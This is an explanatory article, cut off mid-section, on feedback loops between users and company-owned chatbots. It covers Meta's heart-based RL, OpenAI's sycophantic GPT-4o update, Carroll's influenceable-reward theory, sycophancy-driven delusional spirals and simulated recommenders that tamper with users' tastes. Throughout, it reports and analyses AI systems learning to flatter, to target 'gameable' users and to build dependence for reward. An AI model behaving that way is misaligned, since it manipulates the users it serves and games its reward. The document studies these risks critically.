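# Personalised feedback loops between users and company-owned AI systems, and the harm they might do

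## How users' reactions change a company's AI system

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants record how people react to them and use those reactions to change how the products behave. People then react to the changed product, and those reactions feed the next change, creating a feedback loop. Many of these products are also personalised, meaning they behave differently towards different users based on information the company or the model has about them. Supporters see these loops as a direct way to make AI serve its users. Critics fear that a system shaped by users' approval will learn to please, steer or exploit them, and will do so differently for each user.

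The products discussed here run mostly on large language models, programs that generate text a fragment at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine which fragment comes next, and training a model means adjusting these numbers. User feedback is any reaction from a product's users. They may give it deliberately, as with a thumbs-up, or the company may infer it from behaviour such as returning the next day.

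### From a click to a new model

Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user clicks the thumbs-up beneath a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When a user gives feedback on a reply from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other chats.

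Clicks cannot train a model directly, because training requires scores for replies that no user has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta dealt with this for its Meta AI chatbot. The team used heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a reply. Only about 0.1% of the model's messages received one. The team assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They over-sampled replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the set. They then trained a second, smaller language model on these examples to estimate the probability that a given reply would receive a heart. This second model is called a reward model, and its output is the reward signal, the score that the next stage trains the main model to raise.

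That stage is reinforcement learning, training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. In Meta's version, the main model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and the best-scoring one guided the update, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta scored the replies on helpfulness, safety and hearts. The reward models for helpfulness and safety, built from expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the team tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. A round of training used 256 high-end processors for one to two days.

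The result is a candidate that no customer has used yet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested such candidates. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat quality, along with safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced model designers also talked to the candidate and judged how it felt, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before deciding whether to release the candidate. If these figures were good, OpenAI could release a candidate despite testers' unease, as it did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days for excessive flattery.

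A single click has very little effect on this process, but a habit shared by many users can have a large one. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the data helped only marginally, and the team relied on the separate safety score to limit the tendency.

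### Four routes from reaction to behaviour

Most people who speak of an AI system "learning from users" mean retraining. Users' reactions also change the system in three other ways, which differ in speed and reach.

| Route | When it takes effect | Does it change the weights? | Does it reach other users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | In the next reply | No | No |
| Memory | In the same user's later chats | No | No |
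| Training on pooled feedback | Usually after weeks or months; about five hours in the fastest documented case | Yes | Yes, everyone who uses that model |
| Choosing between versions by A/B test | When the trial ends | It selects among versions whose weights may already differ | Yes, once the winning version goes out |

A model processes the earlier conversation each time it replies, so a complaint affects its next answer. If someone asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects, the next reply will probably be just the yes or no. The complaint doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation unless the feedback also reaches the system by another route.

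Users' reactions can change the system through memory, the stored notes about a user that the system places in the model's input. When ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024, it depended largely on explicit cues, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later design, in which a background process reads past chats and writes the notes. If a user objects to a topic once, the assistant may therefore still avoid it months later. The 2026 version also updates the notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip later describes a past one. On some plans and in some regions, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of the notes and correct it.

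*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that a note in an AI system's memory is easy to delete, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights. However, OpenAI may train on saved memories as well as chats when the relevant setting is on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

The thumbs-up described above was used for training on pooled feedback. This produces a pooled model, one set of weights trained on many users' reactions and served to all of them. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor can release a retrained model about every five hours. The method, which they call real-time RL, is reinforcement learning on live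 use, with the updated model released to users within hours. Cursor still works in batches and tests each one before release. In full continual learning, the weights would change while the model is in use, so training and deployment would no longer be separate stages. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that this had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models.

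Training need not depend on buttons either. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn ordinary follow-up messages into changes of weight. They show the model the user's next message and ask how probable each fragment of its earlier reply would have been had it known what was coming. The training signal for a fragment is

log [ P(fragment | conversation, follow-up) / P(fragment | conversation) ],

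where both probabilities also take account of the reply up to that fragment. A negative value makes the fragment less likely in future, and a positive value makes it more likely. In the yes-or-no example, the surplus words after "yes" score badly. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the scores of four small open models on two standard tests of alignment and instruction-following. The team also shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's own unstated preferences. It would then be as good a guide to someone's interests as their replies are, and no better.

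Companies use A/B tests to decide, from users' behaviour, whether a change such as retraining, a rewritten instruction or a new feature reaches everyone. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, compares this to evolution by selection, or to reinforcement learning with a reward of either 0 or 1. It predicts that companies will select mainly for retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, because retention is easier to measure than helpfulness and more closely tied to revenue. The essay concedes that each test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update, and doubts that such testing had played a major role in shaping models by the time it was written. That bit matters more when the same user reaction has already served as a reward in training. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattery, a flattering model gains from them in training and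 again in the trial that is supposed to catch mistakes.

### Three meanings of "personalised"

A pooled model can treat people differently without storing anything about them, by responding to cues in the conversation such as vocabulary, stated opinions or signs of distress. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports an experiment in which conversation context made models mirror users' political views more, but only when it revealed something about those views. Users judged the models' inferences about their politics accurate about half the time, so models can pick up such cues, but not reliably.

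The word's second meaning is memory, where all users share the same weights but each has different notes in the input. These notes cause problems of their own. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models with information about the user and found that they brought personal details into tasks where these were irrelevant and offered a narrower range of options. The models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

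Training separately for each user or organisation is the most literal form of personalisation and, so far, the least common. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) gives each user an add-on of about 32,000 numbers, which the system can update from new feedback while the shared model stays fixed. *WASP* (2026) keeps adapting weights as a user's history grows, and on seven of eight measures it did better than methods with a fixed picture of the user. Both are research systems, and commercial versions are mostly for organisations. The startup Engram trains models on customers' own information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, and Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of its model for particular organisations.

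Most documented products thus combine one model, trained on data pooled from many users, with a memory of each user. They don't train a separate model for each customer, so they don't support the claim that a company is training a separate manipulator for each one. A shared model could still learn to handle different people differently without separate training.

### What the company controls

The company chooses which user reaction to use as a signal. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that hearts cause retention, since they may mark people who already liked the product. A user who taps a heart has no way of knowing that the company chose hearts partly as a proxy for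 whether users return.

The company also holds the records and decides who may read them and what to release. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that contractors for OpenAI have reviewed real ChatGPT conversations. Memory summaries can give these reviewers further context, even without usernames.

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed what the feedback features let people do. About three-quarters of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, while 29% had written comments. Of the 152 who had written comments, about one in nine had heard anything back. People must use the product before they can comment on it, and the interface encourages quick individual ratings and discourages feedback from groups. Users also cannot change a rating after submitting it, so somebody who welcomes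 a piece of advice tonight and regrets it next month cannot withdraw their approval. People can argue about ChatGPT on Reddit and other forums, but there is no clear path from those discussions into training.

The respondents were mostly young and unusually familiar with AI, and the authors do not present them as representative. The analysis of the interface depends less on who answered, though OpenAI has changed some features since then. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found no official standard for feedback tools of this kind, so none obliges a company to improve them.

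### The argument for harm and the case against it

The worry about these loops rests on five premises, and the evidence for one may be strong where the evidence for another is thin.

1. Reactions are an imperfect measure of a person's interests. People react to what they notice, and often at odd moments. At Meta, the engineers behind *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries cluster, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups gives credit for flattery.
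2. Training exploits the gap. Reinforcement learning raises whatever score it receives, and the cheapest way to a higher score may be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what its designers meant it to measure.
3. Personal cues let the system exploit each person differently. Some people are gameable users, from whom a system can obtain positive feedback by harmful means. A model that recognises them could treat them badly and everyone else well.
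4. Speed outruns checking. Safety tests describe the version that testers examined, and a fast loop may have replaced it before anyone has studied its effects.
5. The owner gains from the result. User feedback costs companies little, and satisfied or captivated users bring in revenue. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, nearly all commercial optimisation centres on measures of individual users that resemble engagement.

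The first two premises would be enough to produce a system that flatters everyone. The third makes the harm personal and harder to find, because averages across all users can look good while a minority does badly. The last two are about whether anyone would catch the problem in time and whether the company would want to correct it.

There is also a case for training on user feedback. Without it, companies train on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that those judgements may not match what ordinary users want. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an early survey of benefits and risks, adds that personalised feedback could give people more control over a technology that companies otherwise shape on their own. It could also help speakers of dialects that current models serve poorly. But the survey warns that the same mechanism that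 makes a system more useful can also lead people to rely on it too much.

There are also arguments for updating models quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish are less likely to tolerate cheating, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. A company that takes five hours to release a faulty model can release a fix just as quickly.

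They state that their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. This is often plausible in programming, because the person who asked for the code can see it fail. But a user who receives flattering advice about a marriage or an illness may never discover what is wrong with it, and may click thumbs-up. How far fast feedback corrects a system therefore depends on how often users can recognise a mistake at the time they react.

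## Theory: why training on reactions can reward changing the user

An AI system's replies can change a user's ability to recognise a mistake. When a company trains the system to raise a score that comes from users, the score can go up because the replies get better by the user's existing standards, or because the user changes and rates the same replies higher. Reinforcement learning rewards both equally. A habit in the system's replies that happens to make users easier to please earns more reward than one that doesn't, so training makes it more common, even if nobody intends harm and the system has no plan.

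### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task by its possible situations, the available actions, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and a single fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. An action can now change both the situation and the person who will judge the next action.

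In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Bob rates exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 once converted. Suppose training maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, much as a recommender system maximises clicks. Bob's original view counts only in the first rating, so the running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep him converted.

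Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person if θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. They then prove a theorem for people who can be in one of two states and can be moved from the first to the second by a single irreversible action. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the second state than it ever could in the first, then adding up moment-by-moment ratings over a long enough period always rewards taking that action. The theorem applies whether or not the change is harmful, so it also covers a tutor that brings a student to enjoy algebra.

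### Why no choice of judge is neutral

The two versions of Bob disagree about what the system should do, and no policy is best by both their standards. An obvious fix is to specify which version of a person should judge, but Carroll's team compared eight ways of choosing the judge and found a flaw in each.

| Objective | Who judges | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It pays to convert people into more generous raters |
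| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even within one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | It can lock in early views, including harmful ones |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the AI | It gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward influence |
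| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, counting only the next reward | Quick tricks still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose, and influence away from that version can still pay |
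| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The usual way of training language models on human preferences comes closest to final reward, because annotators compare replies after reading them. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can lead them to prefer a reply. A thumbs-up has the same weakness, since the user clicks it after reading the reply that may have swayed them.

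Optimising for the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll's team imagines a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie values today and optimises for that over many conversations. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Retraining the chatbot later may not help, because if it has kept Charlie thinking this way, he may endorse the same patterns again.

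Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which self should count. If the "influence" in Bob's case were an exercise programme that he hated at first and later valued, many people would approve of it, although the mathematics would be the same. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate. A company makes that judgement when it picks thumbs-ups or return visits as its reward, even if nobody there thinks of it that way. The examples are deliberately small and assume that everyone's reward functions are known. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

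### How personal cues make harm pay

A calculation shows why personalisation matters. Suppose every user gives honest replies a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and 2% of users are gameable. Gameable users give a thumbs-up to validating replies, which endorse whatever the user has said, 90% of the time, and the other users do so 40% of the time.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 |
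| Validate everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41 |
| Validate only the gameable 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

This score favours honesty by a wide margin unless the model can tell users apart, in which case it favours validating exactly the people whom validation may harm. In training experiments with simulated users, models learned this kind of targeting when 2% of the users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback.

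The average rises by only 0.006. An A/B test would need roughly 100,000 ratings for each version to detect that difference reliably. A company that detected it would see an improvement.

The cue that identifies gameable users does not have to be perfect. Validation gains 0.3 with each gameable user and loses 0.2 with each of the others, so it raises the average reward whenever more than 40% of the people who show the cue are gameable. If only 2% of all users are gameable, the cue must be about 33 times as common among them as among everyone else. A single phrase will seldom be that informative, but a month of stored notes about someone who keeps asking the assistant to confirm that the neighbours are spying on them might be. By this calculation, the danger grows the more information a model has about each user.

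### Influence that pays off later

Some kinds of influence lower reward at first and raise it later. Suppose an honest assistant earns a reward of 0.6 in each of ten chats, for a total of 6.0. Another policy earns 0.5 in each of the first two chats while it builds dependence, then 0.8 in each of the next eight, for a total of 7.4. The two totals are equal after the third chat, and the policy that builds dependence is ahead from the fourth.

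If the company scores each reply separately, the policy that makes users dependent does worse than honesty in the first two chats, so training discourages it before any dependence forms. But if dependent users return more often, an A/B test that counts returning users favours the version that made them dependent.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this combination of short-sighted training and longer-term selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learning system's incoming data caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like or who its users are. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" when the system learns as if the incentive weren't there, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

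In one test, a program repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting scored half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next round. The researchers set the program to value only the current round, so the correct choice was always to defect. Cooperating stood for the unwanted behaviour of investing now to improve one's future circumstances. Ordinary learning programs almost never cooperated, so they passed the test.

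The researchers then added an outer loop. Many copies of the program learned side by side, and at intervals the loop replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. This selection often led large populations to cooperate, which was the better long-term strategy, although every copy still trained on immediate reward alone. A company that trains on single replies and then chooses between versions by user retention has the same arrangement, though with far fewer rounds of selection.

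Q-learning, a standard method that estimates an action's value from the rewards that have followed it, also failed the test, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because cooperative moves mostly came after other cooperative moves and so collected the higher rewards. A company could make the same mistake with chatbot logs. The dependence-building policy averages 0.74 per chat against 0.6 for honesty, because most of its ratings come from people it has already made dependent. Scoring single replies protects against this only if the company compares replies to users in the same condition.

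Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing someone a topic increases their interest in it, and that people visit more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. With the outer loop, the system's predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation and were testing whether selection would amplify them. It did so only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may look safer than strong ones. A remedy that rotated learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own influence, worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Studies of real recommenders call the incentive to change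 users "user tampering".

### Why repeated retraining may settle in a bad place

Companies usually respond to a change in users' behaviour by retraining on fresh data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when companies do this repeatedly. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

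Write w for a model's weights and D(w) for the data that people produce once the company has released that model. Each round of retraining then follows the rule

next w = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(current w),

where loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

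ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly people's behaviour shifts when the weights change. The other two numbers describe the loss: γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the weights or the data change. Roughly, the process may never settle if people react too strongly to each new version. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so with retraining its prediction alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. A chatbot would behave similarly if its owner made it warmer after complaints about coldness, then cooler after complaints about flattery.

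Large language models don't meet these conditions, because a neural network's loss is not shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its weights, and again looks for stable points. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the original guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that chatbots will settle, though they still might.

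A loop that settles may still settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst available model. A small version has one weight, w, between −1 and 1. People respond to the model by producing the number z = 0.75w, and the loss is −wz + w²/2, where lower is better. Retraining treats z as fixed, and for a fixed z the loss is lowest when w equals z. Each round therefore multiplies w by 0.75, taking it from 1 to 0.75, then 0.56, and on towards 0. After people have responded to the new model, the loss is −0.25w², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and on towards 0, the worst value possible. Each round leaves the company worse off, even though it lowers the loss on the latest data.

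To avoid this, Miller and colleagues recommend that the learner predict how people will react and account for those reactions. That can reduce the company's losses, but it doesn't protect users. A system that predicts how its replies will change people and then maximises their future thumbs-ups is optimising the real-time objective under which converting Bob was the best policy.

### How an agreeable chatbot can mislead a rational user

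A model's influence on a user's beliefs can build up within a single conversation, without any change to the model's weights. Training still matters, because training on approval can make the model more agreeable to begin with. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user to test whether careful reasoning would protect her.

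In their model, the user starts out undecided between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a three-fifths probability of pointing towards the truth. It then replies either impartially, by reporting one of the two at random, or sycophantically, by reporting or inventing whatever best supports what she has just said. Each reply has a probability π of being sycophantic. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

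Suppose that vaccines are safe. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones would take her from complete uncertainty to over 99% confidence in the false claim. Chandra's team calls this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals.

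Banning false statements reduced the effect but didn't remove it, because a chatbot that tells only the truth can still choose whichever of two true items best fits the user's view. In the model, when she voices the false claim, she hears evidence for it 64% of the time, which is how often at least one of the two items supports it. When she voices the true claim, she hears misleading evidence only 16% of the time. While she is undecided, these rates average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once her confidence in the false claim passes about 71%, most of what she hears supports it, and her confidence tends to keep rising.

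Chandra and colleagues also warned the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she tried to work out from the conversation how sycophantic this one was. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. With warned users, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the one that invented evidence, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

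The simulated user has no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult, and the team chose probabilities that were plausible and convenient, so the model's rates are not estimates for real people. The model does show that rationality isn't a complete defence. Other formal work reaches similar conclusions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that people can be misled without any bias towards confirming evidence if the AI draws its examples from cases that fit their hypothesis while they believe it is drawing from the world at large. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) does not assume an ideal reasoner. It models an opinion that can settle into either of two states, one of them delusional, depending on the user's biases and liking for flattery, the assistant's sycophancy and the quality of the sources.

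### Objections to the argument

Companies mostly train on single replies, which rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for manipulation that works slowly. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this short horizon also hides long-term harm. Clickbait raises clicks today and erodes trust later, so training on immediate clicks rewards it, and a system has a reason to avoid it only if its training counts later effects. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Even when a company trains on single replies, it can reward slow manipulation again by selecting the versions that retain the most users.

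Another possible safeguard is the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which Meta used in its training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to

(starting model's probability of that reply) × e^(β × reward),

where β now stands for the pressure to raise the reward, and a stronger penalty means a smaller β. Applied to the 2% example, the formula shows what the penalty can do. Suppose that the starting model validates everyone 10% of the time. With β = 1, training raises this to 13% for gameable users and lowers it to 8% for the others. With β = 10, the figures are 69% and 1.5%. A stronger penalty makes the change smaller, but the model still moves towards validating the people who reward it. The shift nearly disappears if the starting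 model almost never validates anyone, since training then has little to amplify. Under strong pressure, a few replies with extreme scores can also reverse the direction that average scores would predict.

Companies can also mix in other rewards, as Meta did with its separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In the 2% example, a second score would have to subtract more than 0.3 from the reward for each validating reply to a gameable user. If it detected the harm only half the time, it would have to subtract more than 0.6 each time it did. Mixing rewards is therefore a defence where the second score can detect the harm.

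Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models score corrections above agreement on factual questions, where mistakes are relatively easy to spot. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common. On the others, it made sycophancy rarer. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on whether the reward model has learned to favour agreement or correction.

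The most hopeful objection is that many users dislike flattery and will mark it down. In the 2% example, their ratings do keep replies honest for the other 98%. Strong dislike can also count for more than mild approval, because the reward model that Shapira's team analyses learns from the average log-odds of people's choices, which gives lopsided preferences extra weight. If people favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

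Once a model can tell which users punish flattery, those users mainly protect themselves. Users with a mistaken belief may not notice that the chatbot is flattering them when it agrees. Shapira's team conjectures, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts than when independent annotators rate them. This would apply to thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot, because users are nearly always rating their own conversations.

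Users who dislike flattery may also leave, which removes their ratings from the data. With the numbers above, validating everyone would score higher than honesty once gameable people made up more than 40% of users. If they started at 2%, about 97% of the other users would have to leave to reach that point, which is implausible for a mass-market assistant. A companion app that attracts lonely people might start much closer to 40%.

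### Whether such a system is misaligned

Suppose a company trains a system to retain users, and the system learns to keep people coming back by weakening whatever would have made them leave. Researchers often define alignment as making a system reliably pursue the target its developers chose, with no hidden goal of its own. By that definition this system is aligned, and the fault lies with the company's choice of target. On a broader view, a system is always aligned with somebody in particular. It can serve its operator and satisfy the user in every chat while leaving that user less able to run their own life.

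The narrow definition helps separate two situations that need different remedies. If the company wanted satisfied users but got flattered ones, the system has missed its owner's target too, and better measurement would help both the company and its users. If the company wanted retention for its own sake, better measurement could harm users more. The broader definition draws attention to harms that ordinary safety tests can miss. A test for deception or hidden goals would find nothing wrong with an obedient and transparent system, and tests of single replies might also find nothing if the harm builds up over months.

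The formal results don't show that every system trained to satisfy its users must eventually work against them. In the ten-chat example, honesty again scores better if dependence raises later scores to only 0.62 instead of 0.8. The argument that this conflict is inevitable relies on people often growing through discomfort that a pleasing assistant would spare them, but discomfort can also do damage, and a user may reasonably prefer comfort. Anyone who says that the user has been harmed has to decide which version of the user should judge, and Carroll's team found no neutral way to decide this.

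### What the owner gains

These difficulties would exist even if companies cared only about their users' welfare, as Carroll and colleagues note, but commercial pressure makes them worse. *RL in Real Life*, an article from the venture capital firm Greylock, recommends personalisation as a way to increase retention and "product stickiness". It describes a product that keeps learning from its users as "the biggest self-reinforcing product moat", meaning an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. Ahmad (2026), in *The Moat Hasn't Disappeared. It Has Been Redefined*, similarly argues that products that control a customer's whole workflow "compound data, and lock in switching costs", though he is writing about business processes, not chatbot ratings.

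Such statements show why an owner might want a feedback loop. They are not evidence that any company has used one to harm people. Customers may also stay with a product because it is good. Most of the companies Greylock spoke to were still experimenting, and the firm says "the jury is still out" on self-improving products. It recommends reinforcement learning for products with many clear, verifiable rewards, such as coding assistants. The commercial motive is just as strong for companionship and personal advice, where such rewards are scarce.

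## What social media ranking showed

Social media companies had a commercial motive to keep users coming back long before AI chatbots existed. Billions of people use social media, and companies tune feeds to each user's reactions, so people who worry about chatbots often treat feeds as the precedent. The ODI, a non-profit that works on trust in data, called its *DCAI #16* webinar "AI chatbots must not be the new social media". Researchers have run field experiments on feeds, some with thousands of people, which provide evidence for checking the comparison.

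### How a feed learns from reactions

About 400 million new posts appear every day on a platform like X, formerly Twitter, and each user reads only a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, ranks them and places advertisements among them. The company earns its money from the advertisements, so it wants people to keep scrolling.

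The ranking depends on predictions of how the user will react. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, such as reposting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Posts with a high combined score go near the top, and the user's reactions to them become data for later predictions. Companies also run A/B tests to find the ranking system that retains the most users, as they can with chatbots.

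### Simulated recommenders that gained by changing tastes

Simulations, including the news simulation by Krueger's team, provided early evidence that a recommender could benefit from changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named this problem "user tampering" and proposed a test for it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have taught it to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

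Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles in a row. For each one, it chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earned a reward for every click. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more attached to their own side, an effect that some studies of real social media users have found.

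Through Q-learning, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, and it mostly showed them what they already liked.

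The detour can get more clicks than showing only left-wing articles. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the right-wing articles raised that user's click rate to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the last 15 articles alone would get about 11, plus any clicks on the first 15. In practice, the advantage was small. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source got similar rewards without deliberately polarising anyone. Yet the recommender learned the tampering strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

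In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such a shift harms users, judged by their original preferences. Their simulated users were more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they had certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, while a short-sighted one that optimised only for the next choice scored 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' original preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. A penalty for unwanted shifts lowered the long-term system's engagement score to 5.28 but raised its score on users' original preferences to 6.21.

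Both teams built the opportunity to manipulate users into their simulations. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted. The simulations show that standard training can find a tampering strategy where one exists, but not whether real people's tastes change as easily as those of the simulated users.

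### What users reacted to and what they wanted

On Twitter, researchers could compare the posts that people reacted to with the posts they said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users and had them install a browser extension that collected the ten tweets Twitter's ranking put first for each user. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's own data service to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

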